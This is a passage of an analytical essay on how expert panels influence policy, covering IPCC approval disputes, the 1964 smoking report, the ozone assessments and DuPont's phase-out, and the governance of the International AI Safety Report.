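Rich countries use their veto too, as the approval of the 2023 synthesis report in Interlaken, Switzerland, shows. The draft summary stated that the 10% of households with the highest emissions per person account for 34–45% of global household emissions, and the bottom 50% for 13–15%. India wanted to add where these people live. About two-thirds of the top group are in developed countries. Most of the bottom half are in Africa, southern and south-east Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of them lack access to modern energy services.

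Kenya, Mexico, Brazil and several other countries supported the addition. *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) reports that the United States opposed it through a long huddle, and that governments eventually approved the original sentence. Bose and Bomzan wrote for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation that generally sides with developing countries, so their choice of examples is not neutral. Still, the approved sentence describes how unequal emissions are but omits where the biggest emitters live, which is what a negotiator would most want to know.

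India joined China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia in asking to delete a mention of carbon dioxide and methane from a sentence on what had caused global warming. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), an account by reporters who sit in on the sessions, the compromise removed the two gases from the sentence and added a footnote giving each gas's contribution in figures. Developing countries also got a warning moved from a footnote into a box. The warning is that most scenarios for future emissions make no explicit assumptions about fairness between countries.

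These edits changed what a hurried reader would notice, but none of them made the summary false, and the footnote on gases is more precise than the words it replaced.

The session ran two days over. Many delegates from developing countries could not change their flights and left before the end. "The ones struggling the most are the ones that are leaving," one delegate told the meeting, close to tears. Bose and Bomzan counted only a handful of developing countries in the room for the formal adoption, among them China, India and Saudi Arabia. Under the consensus rule, a government can block a sentence only if its delegates are there to object, so countries that can afford large delegations and flexible tickets have more veto power.

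### Whether approval binds the governments that give it

The best reason to require government approval is that governments cannot easily disown a text they have approved. A negotiator who claims at a climate conference that the science is unsettled has to explain why their own government agreed to the opposite, sentence by sentence, a few months earlier. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the governments of the world had approved the latest assessment and so had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck and Hulme regard approval as one of the main reasons why policymakers see the IPCC as legitimate. They add that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some usefully alert authors to passages that are too abstract. Campaigners have also begun to cite the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

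The UN-backed panel on biodiversity (IPBES) and UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* have copied the procedure. Neither of the AI bodies requires government sign-off.

How firmly approval binds a government is less certain. In October 2018 the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of its special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States, under President Donald Trump, stated for the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, four IPCC members (the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia) refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, fearing that others would use it to call for stronger action.

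In January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the US government to withdraw from the IPCC, along with dozens of other international bodies. The practical effect is not entirely clear, because any member of the UN or WMO may belong to the IPCC. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, still counted 195 member states in October, the same number as in 2023. Kate Calvin, an American who was formerly NASA's chief scientist, was still co-chairing the working group on cutting emissions in March. A government that stays away from approval sessions can truthfully say that it never agreed to the text, but it also gives up the chance to object. The next summary may therefore be franker on points where the United States used to resist.

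Approval makes it more embarrassing for a government to reject the science, but a government that doesn't mind the embarrassment can still reject it. Approval still has some value. In 2018 the four countries fought over the word "welcome" but did not get the report withdrawn or rewritten, and everyone else kept using it.

But approval also lets governments remove text they find inconvenient. Their influence begins well before the summary is written, because they also approve each report's outline. De Pryck and Hulme note that some governments have objected at that stage to terms such as "fossil fuel". They conclude that governments may make reports less relevant to policy by steering them away from the most contested political questions, even though government involvement is meant to make reports more relevant.

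Whether governments should approve the text depends largely on what they disagree about. Approval seems to have been most valuable in 1995, when many governments still doubted that people were changing the climate, and getting Saudi Arabia to accept a sentence justified a long argument over an adjective. It seems to have been most harmful in 2014, when governments were disputing which countries should do what, because almost any clear finding on that subject weakens some country's negotiating position.

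Researchers have suggested ways to limit the damage. One is to draw more attention to the chapters and the technical summary, a longer digest for specialists, since governments accept these without going through them line by line. Another is to give the most political questions to separate groups that governments do not control. The first would take little effort, and governments have already agreed to the texts, but few officials or journalists read past the short summary, which is why governments fight over it.

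### Consensus beyond the summary

Some governments now want more of the IPCC's work to depend on their unanimous agreement. The IPCC's principles call for a review of its rules at least every five years. The pandemic stopped the review due in 2020, and governments took it up again in Bangkok in March 2026. In a paper for that meeting, the IPCC (2026) listed twelve topics that its bureau thought most important. Most were practical, such as copyright, the timing of conflict-of-interest forms and guidance on using artificial intelligence. None would have changed line-by-line approval, though one included ideas for helping developing countries send more delegates to approval sessions.

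Saudi Arabia and India wanted the IPCC to take every decision by consensus, which Saudi Arabia said should include decisions on procedure. The IPCC's principles currently ask members to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. The Netherlands opposed a wider requirement, warning that it would hamper decisions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), governments agreed only to return to the review at future sessions, "as appropriate". They left divided over whether the review had ended or just begun.

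Governments also disagreed about whether the minutes of each session should show which country had said what. Germany and France wanted them to. India answered that the number of countries speaking for or against a position does not matter in a body that works by consensus. But because one objection can stop a decision in such a body, readers have more reason to want to know who objected.

A third argument was about a workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. The physical science working group had attached an account of the workshop to its progress report as an annex. Saudi Arabia, with India's support, demanded that it be removed, arguing that governments would have to approve such an annex line by line. That would have meant approving an account of a scientific meeting before anyone had assessed the science. The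 IPCC's legal officer replied that progress reports are not IPCC products. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, refused to delete the annex, and the meeting moved on without formally noting the report.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The longest of these disputes is over the timetable for the seventh assessment, which governments have failed to agree on at six sessions in a row, beginning in January 2024. They set the timetables for the previous two assessments "with little difficulty", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

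Governments disagree about whether all three working group reports should be published in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The stocktake is due to finish at the UN climate conference in late 2028. Many developed countries and small island states want all three reports published in time. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

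Supporters of delay argue that it is fairer, because a ministry with two or three climate specialists will struggle to review several long drafts in quick succession, and its comments will be thinner than those of a rich country with a large team. The argument for speed is that a report published after the stocktake cannot inform it. Both arguments have merit, and motives are hard to judge from outside. An oil exporter may sincerely want more time for review and also gain from a stocktake with no new report on how to cut emissions. But many small island states prefer the faster timetable despite having some of the smallest delegations, which suggests that limited staff does not fully explain the calls for delay.

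Governments narrowed the choice to four options at a session in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Bomzan (2026) describes the options in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
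| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Even the two fastest options would only partly meet the stocktake's needs. Bomzan notes that its technical phase ends in June 2028, and under every option only the physical science report would be out by then. The other two reports could still reach ministers before the final conference, but the experts preparing the stocktake would have finished their work without them.

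The session ended without a choice. Skea suspended it after it had overrun and, as in Interlaken, many delegations from the poorest countries and small islands had left.

By then the dispute had spread to the budget. Some countries objected to proposals that seemed to favour one timetable, and without an agreed budget the IPCC's secretariat may not spend even the money it holds. Governments met again online in early December. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting reports that they agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and again put off deciding the timetable. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

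The ozone panels avoid this kind of deadlock because the Montreal Protocol sets a deadline for each review, which a party could delay only by getting the treaty changed. The IPCC's bureau selected its authors in 2025, and they are already drafting chapters without knowing when they are due. Skea said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. Governments will not discuss the timetable again until the next plenary session.

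## Judging whether a panel changed minds and policy

A panel's report can change what people believe, what they do, or what governments require of them. These effects may come years apart, and one can happen without the others. For example, many smokers accept that cigarettes cause cancer but keep smoking.

To credit a panel with changing opinion or policy, we have to estimate what would have happened without it. This is especially hard for panels because governments usually commission them when evidence is already accumulating, so opinion was probably shifting before the members first met. Most people then hear of the findings through the press, and it is hard to tell whether they responded to the experts or to the amount of coverage. Unrelated events may also push opinion or policy in the same direction.

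Three rival accounts of what panels do make different predictions. If panels create agreement, people who already had access to the studies should change their position soon after the report. If panels only certify existing agreement, those people should have changed their position before the report. If interests decide the outcome and panels supply a respectable reason for it, people who stand to lose money should keep resisting whatever the experts conclude, and those who stop resisting should have something to gain.

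### Smoking: what people believed

The usual evidence that the 1964 committee changed minds is a pair of polls cited by the National Library of Medicine, in which the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The change looks smaller in a longer series of polls, in which Gallup repeatedly asked whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer (collected in Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018, *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*).

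| Date of poll | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% |
| June–July 1957 | 50% |
| July 1958 | 44% |
| June 1959 | 55% |
| June 1961 | 50% |
| June 1962 | 47% |
| July 1963 | 53% |
| March 1964 | 62% |
| July 1969 | 67% |
| April 1972 | 71% |
| August 1977 | 81% |

The 1958 figure was a low point, and the 78% probably came from a different question, since Gallup got only 67% a year later. Only the nine-point rise between July 1963 and March 1964 might be due to the committee. That is a large rise for eight months, but belief had risen by 11 points between July 1958 and June 1959, when no committee was at work.

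Few Americans can have first learned from the committee that smoking might cause lung cancer. In June 1954, 90% told Gallup that they had heard or read this. Three years later, 77% had heard of a report on the subject by the American Cancer Society, a level of attention that George Gallup called phenomenal. People lacked a reason to believe what they had heard, and the committee seems to have given some of them one.

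The 1964 Surgeon General's report did not persuade most smokers. CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) cites a government survey from 1966 in which more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". The tobacco companies made the same argument, and the committee had written its five criteria partly to answer it. In a Harris poll the same year, only 40% of Americans called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. The 2014 volume concludes that public beliefs did not change dramatically after 1964, even though the CDC office behind it also produces the Surgeon General's reports and so has some reason to rate their influence highly.

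Smoking among doctors had fallen earlier, from about 60% in 1949 to about 30% by 1964. Most of that fall came before the committee reported, as one would expect if the report mainly certified what many doctors already thought. But in a 1965 survey of doctors in Oregon, 36% said they had changed their use of tobacco in response to the report.

### Smoking: what people did

Annual consumption per adult had risen almost every year of the twentieth century and stood at 4,345 cigarettes in 1963. In a foreword to the book by LeMaistre and colleagues, Kenneth Warner of the University of Michigan writes that it fell by 15% in the three months after the report. The shock then wore off and addicted smokers went back to cigarettes, so the fall for 1964 as a whole was 5%.

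Consumption had fallen by a similar amount before, without an official panel. It dropped by about 6% in 1954, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, after newspapers first gave wide coverage to tumours in mice and death rates among smokers. Consumption rose steeply after that drop, but after 1964 it never returned to its 1963 level.

Even so, the next few years hardly look like a turning point. American Heritage notes that cigarette sales set new records in 1965 and 1966. Consumption per adult stayed below its peak, but total sales could still rise because there were more adults. *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, Blizzard's analysis of Gallup's polls, finds that the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972 and began to fall steadily only after that.

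A report can affect some groups even when total smoking stays flat, though. Aizer and Stroud (2010), in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health*, used records of about 50,000 women who were pregnant between 1959 and 1966. Clinics asked the women about their smoking at the time, so the answers did not depend on later recall. The total number of cigarettes the women smoked hardly changed after the report. But women who had finished high school cut down at once, while women who hadn't finished smoked more. The gap in smoking rates between the two groups grew from about five percentage points to nearly ten by 1966.

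Aizer and Stroud found the same pattern in blood samples from some of the women, which they tested for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. This is evidence against the possibility that educated women had only become more embarrassed to admit smoking. The change was also larger in cities where educated people lived mostly among other educated people. With four more years of schooling, a woman in one of those cities became nearly four percentage points less likely to smoke after the report, compared with less than one point elsewhere. This suggests that friends and neighbours passed the news on or made it easier to quit.

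This is the best evidence that the report itself changed behaviour, because the break comes in the right year and among the people most likely to have read about it. But it comes from pregnant women recruited through public clinics at 12 urban medical centres, who were poorer than average and had a special reason to worry about their health. Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Aizer and Stroud cite a study that found no break in 1964, based on smoking histories that people recalled decades later. They also cite Warner's 1977 estimate that sales would have kept rising without the report. If his projection is right, the report had an effect even though sales only held level.

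### From a finding to a law

The second phase of Terry's plan, on remedies, never fully took place. Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the Public Health Service, had said before the committee began work that telling citizens to stop smoking was not the federal government's job. Officials therefore mostly limited themselves to informing the public.

In 1965 Congress required every cigarette packet to carry the label "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The committee had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so "may" considerably understated its finding. The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission from taking new action on cigarette advertising for four years. Observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in exchange for this protection, and historians have since shown how the industry used its government connections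 to keep the law weak.

The tobacco companies didn't accept the finding either, even though they had been able to veto the panel's members. For decades they followed a common plan, begun in December 1953, to deny the harm, attack the evidence and pay for research that drew attention elsewhere. The American Medical Association lent their denials some credibility. Its 1964 brochure for the public described "suspected health hazards" on which experts were divided, and it opposed warning labels. According to CDC, historians have linked the association's position to its need for votes from tobacco-growing states in its fight against Medicare.

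One of the few measures of the 1960s with a visible effect on smoking began in 1967, when the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to require broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements to also give time to the case against smoking. The three main networks ran 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968. Consumption per adult fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, which ended the obligation to run the replies, and consumption rose again for a time.

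The Surgeon General's 1986 report, which concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, probably sped up a movement that had started without it. Restrictions on smoking in public places spread from 1973, before there was much evidence that other people's smoke does harm. Arizona and Minnesota acted because non-smokers found smoke unpleasant and had begun to organise. Between 1985 and 1988, the number of communities with such laws nearly quadrupled, to more than 300.

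By 2022, consumption had fallen to 759 cigarettes per adult. Warner estimates that smoking has killed 20 to 25 million Americans since 1964 and that tobacco control has prevented at least 10 million more deaths. The committee deserves part of the credit, because its finding that smoking causes disease gave later campaigners, judges and legislators something to cite. But preventing those deaths also took taxes, lawsuits, advertising limits and smoke-free laws, none of which the report guaranteed.

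### Ozone: reports beside treaty dates

The ozone assessments came much closer to decisions. The table draws on chronologies from WMO and NOAA.

| Year | Scientific report | Treaty step |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | International assessment | Vienna Convention |
| 1987 | | Montreal Protocol |
| 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel | |
| 1989 | Full assessment | |
| 1990 | | London amendment |
| 1991 | Full assessment | |
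| 1992 | Supplement on methyl bromide | Copenhagen amendment |
| 1994 | Full assessment | |
| 1995 | | Vienna adjustment |
| 1997 | | Montreal amendment |
| 1998 | Full assessment | |
| 1999 | | Beijing amendment |

Four of the five revisions came a year after a full assessment. This timing is weak evidence that the assessments influenced the revisions, because the Protocol schedules the reports before the reviews. The order would be much the same even if no delegate read the reports. The period from 1985 to 1988, before the treaty's own panels existed, is a fairer test.

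Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without knowing what was destroying ozone over Antarctica. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later told the Senate (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005) that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and that models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. British scientists had reported in 1985 that ozone over one Antarctic station fell each spring to about 40% below its level in the 1960s, but most researchers regarded this as an anomaly that might have natural causes. An expedition to find the cause was still making flights when delegates settled the final text in September 1987, and its first results came out about two weeks after they signed.

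The delegates did have the 1985 assessment, which projected what would happen if CFC production kept growing. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) calls that assessment essential to breaking ten years of deadlock. This judgment relies partly on Benedick, who had been in the negotiations, and Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone treaties, so it does not independently confirm the view of either.

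### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, and its conduct is the best test of the claim that interests decide policy. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the company's pursuit of profit did much to shape the treaty, along with public fear of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home.

There is a good case that DuPont had a financial interest in a treaty limiting CFCs. After Americans turned against aerosols in the 1970s, the company had too much capacity and could not raise its prices. European firms kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the unilateral American ban. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a handful of large companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay that much while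 CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments limiting CFCs. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's price. Unlike an American law, a treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals.

Yet most of this was already true in 1980. DuPont knew of possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when CFCs were already a poor business. It stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s, after the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration had shown little interest in regulation. DuPont's commercial incentive stayed roughly constant, so it cannot by itself explain why the company acted in 1986 and not before.

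One thing that changed was the science DuPont was using. In June 1986 two of its staff, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to calculate the effects of rising CFC production, using models and assumptions similar to those in the 1985 assessment. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers agreed that production should not rise above its existing level, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits. The calculation did not depend on the Antarctic hole. But the hole had alarmed the public and brought the Environmental Protection Agency back to the subject, and Steed thought that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted first. The assessment and the public alarm came within a year of each other, and nobody has found a convincing way to measure their separate effects.

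The events of March 1988 are easier to interpret. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators that the company stop making CFCs. He wrote, in a letter quoted in the campaigning case study *Du Pont*, that the evidence did not yet point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel published its conclusions, including the ozone loss it had measured over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed immediately recommended cutting production. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

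Heckert said afterwards that DuPont had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Another executive told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the evidence alone drove the decision. The company had been moving towards substitutes for two years, it expected the panel's findings to bring faster regulation, and its head of external affairs wanted it to announce first and take the credit. A manager at its British rival ICI said that everyone already knew CFCs were finished.

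These points explain why DuPont was ready to act, but they do not explain the timing. Nothing about the market for refrigerants changed between 4 and 24 March. The company also took a risk. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that substitutes for the most important uses were at least five years away. Some of the hoped-for profit never came. Electronics firms, which bought DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigned the process to need no cleaning. Congress then taxed the windfall on the old chemicals and restricted some of the new ones.

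### Parson's argument, and what it can explain

Parson's central thesis in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, his 2003 history of the treaties, is that a scientific claim can be widely known and well supported and still change nobody's behaviour until an assessment endorses it. The weeks around the Trends Panel fit this well. The ground stations had been collecting their records for decades, and the expedition's evidence that chlorine was destroying Antarctic ozone had been public since the previous autumn. Heckert knew of all this when he wrote his letter, but he did not have a joint verdict by more than 100 scientists, one of them his own employee.

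An assessment might have this power partly because a company can no longer pick the mildest of several competing reports. Once a single international body that included industry's own scientist had issued a finding, companies could only accept it or attack everyone in the field. The National Research Council notes that the scientists who led the assessments helped by pressing reluctant colleagues to give an overall judgement, even where it went beyond the published papers.

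The Trends Panel is an imperfect example because it also re-analysed the measurements, so its influence may owe as much to what it discovered as to its role as a panel. The 1985 assessment is a better example for Parson's thesis, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the ozone hole.

The panel influenced regulators as well as DuPont. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, cited it when he called on governments to go beyond the Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). By then scientists had worked out that the Antarctic hole would recover only if the level of chlorine in the stratosphere fell. The hole had appeared after chlorine passed two parts per billion, and the level was already about three and rising. Holding it steady would make the hole permanent, and the 50% cut agreed in Montreal was too small to lower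 it. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. When a further assessment in 1991 found faster losses than expected, DuPont moved its own deadline up to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported.

The panels on other subjects make a useful comparison because they served the same treaty and the same delegates but had very different results. The National Research Council credits the technology panel with substantial influence. The panel's engineers told governments which uses could do without CFCs, and often solved the remaining problems while working out the answer. But the council found no evidence that the substance of the reports on environmental effects ever mattered in the policy debates. The probable reason is that hardly anyone disputed that more ultraviolet light would be harmful. Delegates were arguing over whether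 ozone loss was real and what it would cost to stop it, so reports on its effects gave them nothing to act on.

The council also doubts that the later reports on the atmosphere were worth the effort. By the 1990s the main conclusion was secure, and each new edition added less to what delegates already knew.

### Climate: influence on texts more than on emissions

The IPCC's first assessment came out in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992. The scientists were certain in 1990 that human emissions would warm the planet, but expected it would take a decade or more to detect the effect beyond doubt. As with ozone, governments agreed to a treaty before the damage was clear.

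Governments were much less willing to agree to cuts. The IPCC had calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. In the convention, industrialised countries accepted only the aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by the end of the decade. It is also unclear how much the report contributed to the treaty. When the General Assembly endorsed the IPCC in 1988, it was already asking about a possible convention, so the panel and the treaty may both have come from the same political concern.

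The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits for industrialised countries, followed the assessment in which governments had approved the sentence about a "discernible human influence". The United States had accepted the sentence, but that summer its Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the country never ratified the Protocol. The senators objected to the cost and to who would bear it, and more agreement about the science would not have resolved that objection.

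The 2015 Paris Agreement probably shows the IPCC's influence more clearly than any other climate treaty. In 2013 the IPCC had reported that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies that temperatures will keep rising until net emissions fall to about zero. The agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of this century, a goal that would have made little sense to negotiators in 1992. The negotiations also influenced the IPCC's work. Small island states had campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they got that figure into the agreement as an aim when there was still little research on it. Governments then asked the IPCC to study it, which led to the 2018 report that four countries refused to "welcome".

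Each country still chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement, and governments acknowledged when they adopted it that the targets fell short of its goals. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 35 billion in 2015 and more than 37 billion in 2023. This increase does not show that the IPCC had no effect, since emissions might have risen faster without it. But any plausible allowance for that still leaves a large gap between the results on climate and on ozone. Over roughly the first ten years of the Montreal Protocol, world use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by nearly 95%, according to the publisher's summary of Parson's book.

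Benedick had expected the ozone model to work for climate too. In the summer of 1987 he recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate change, because findings would be more credible if they came from a larger and more varied group than the few scientists then issuing them. Governments got such a body the next year, and by most measures it has been more scientifically thorough than the ozone panels.

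In 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, Maxwell and Briscoe thought that ozone and climate policy differed in who pays. A few chemical companies could earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, and their customers shared a small extra cost. The costs of cutting carbon dioxide fall heavily on particular industries and regions, while the benefits are spread over everyone. Coal companies had no equivalent of DuPont's new refrigerants to sell. Cheap solar panels and batteries have since given some large firms and countries a reason to want faster cuts. If the argument about interests is right, this should do more for climate policy than further agreement among scientists.

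### Which explanation fits which case

Certification describes the 1964 committee's effect on doctors and scientists fairly well, since Burney, the Royal College of Physicians and many others had already reached its main conclusion. It describes the effect on the general public less well, since some people changed their minds or habits within weeks. Interests explain most of what Congress did next.

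Ozone best supports the idea that panels create agreement. Ten years of competing reports had settled little, but governments and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed position soon after joint reports came out. Interests mattered too, but mainly to how the companies that stood to lose reacted. DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed they were dangerous, and tobacco companies had declared their commitment to public health in newspaper advertisements in 1954. DuPont kept its promise when it had something else to sell, but the tobacco companies had no substitute and spent decades arguing that the research was not credible.

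The climate record fits the third explanation best on emissions and worst on treaty wording. Saudi Arabia would not have needed to fight over an adjective in Madrid if panels only supplied reasons for what governments already wanted. Governments that contest a summary line by line evidently expect it to affect what other countries can demand of them.

The explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different people. A panel can settle the facts for people who were undecided, and this matters most when they include someone with the power to act and little to lose by it. DuPont's management was in that position in March 1988. In 1965 the committee's finding went to a Congress where tobacco-growing states had powerful allies, and Congress required a label saying that smoking "may" be hazardous.

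## The International AI Safety Report

At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to have independent experts write a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to deliver it. The UK government said the practice of the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the rules for the work. But the rules give governments no power to approve the text, and they give the chair more power than any of the older panels gave theirs.

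### The mandate

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. It calls for an up-to-date, policy-neutral synthesis of the scientific literature, without recommendations, and leaves the scope to the chair. Bengio, as chair, limited it to general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots, but not a program that only plays chess.

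*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full report, addresses three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques reduce them. The 1964 committee could give a verdict on each disease because its critics disputed a definite claim. The report's questions are too broad to have a single answer that a newspaper could print or a company could deny. Their breadth probably made it easier for a large group to agree on a text, but it also makes the report's influence harder to trace.

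*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full report, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report aims to ease this dilemma by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are.

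The reports have mostly kept to the ban on recommendations. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came closest to breaking it. Its conclusion said the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. Like the 1964 committee's phrase about "appropriate remedial action", this is a judgement about policy, but it doesn't recommend a specific one.

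### A chair with the last word

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording, and he appoints the senior advisers. Unlike the 1964 committee or the IPCC's authors, he doesn't need anyone's agreement, though he has to keep the cooperation of the people whose reputations give the report credibility.

Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the team of more than 30 people who wrote the 2026 report. Most of the writers came from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups. The report also had 24 senior advisers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The total number of contributing experts rose from 75 for the interim report to 96 for the first full report and more than 100 for the second.

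Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The nations invited to Bletchley each nominate one member, as do the EU, the UN and, since the first full report, the OECD. On a UK government list from July 2025, about half of the countries' nominees worked for a ministry or public agency, and most of the rest were academics or ran research institutes. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer. According to the same page, members are also meant to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

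The panel must meet at least twice during the work on each report. Since October 2025 the reports have stated that the panel gives "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy. If discussion doesn't settle a disagreement between members, the chair decides. A nominee can therefore argue against a sentence but cannot block it, and a group of governments could not delete a chart as IPCC delegates did in 2014. The drawback is that governments can ignore the text with little consequence, since none of them has approved any of it.

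The other contributors haven't formally endorsed the text either. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 report, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The reason is practical, since more than a hundred people could not all agree to every sentence of a document this long in a few months. But an official who asks who endorses a particular finding gets a weaker answer than readers of the 1964 report did. Bengio is responsible for the text, the writers jointly had "full discretion" over it, and any of them may disagree with the finding.

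### Who reads the drafts

For the interim report, Bengio excluded input from companies to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion was incomplete because Kitano already sat on the panel as Japan's nominee. Bengio also took comments from only a few civil society organisations. In a closing note, he acknowledged that excluding companies had a drawback, since they drive most of the advances in AI and do much of the research on its risks. He therefore invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next edition.

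Companies and civil society organisations are now a regular part of the review. The 2025 report lists 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations as reviewers, and the 2026 report lists 18 and 30. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on both reports. OpenAI joined for the 2026 report, while Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the 2025 list, is not on the 2026 one.

The division between the two groups is loose. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, appears under civil society. At least five of the civil society reviewers in 2026, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, also had staff among the writers. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and different staff may have done the writing and the reviewing. Still, an organisation is unlikely to be the harshest critic of a chapter its own staff worked on.

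For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts of the sections on their subjects. The panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then read a consolidated draft. The writers and the chair considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate". Under the rules, the secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

The published list of roles includes no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors, who check that authors have dealt with each serious objection. Readers can see who commented, but the reports do not include the comments or the writers' replies. If a report contained an error like the IPCC's about Himalayan glaciers, outsiders would have no record of the review to consult.

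Because the field moves quickly, the report's rules let its writers cite work that has not passed peer review. To help readers judge the sources, the writers put an asterisk in the reference list next to anything published by an AI company and any preprint where at least half the authors work for one.

Companies and government nominees reviewed the draft of the first full report, and Bengio thanked the companies and civil society groups for making it more comprehensive. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page introducing the report, says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That can't be literally true, and it would be more accurate to say that none of these groups could insist on a change.

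### How the reports record disagreement

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they don't. The interim report describes a wide split over the pace of progress. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The report also suggests that researchers disagree about the larger dangers because they have different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what steps society will take to limit the risks, and how well those steps will work. This explanation is more useful than a statement that opinions vary, because officials can watch for evidence on each point.

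Members of the advisory panel who still object after seeing a near-final draft can also have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report's "Differing views" page records the objection of one person, Ciarán Seoighe of the research funding body Science Foundation Ireland, who thought the tone was "excessively negative". Although the text said the future was not fixed, he worried that its language could make humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken its effect on policymakers.

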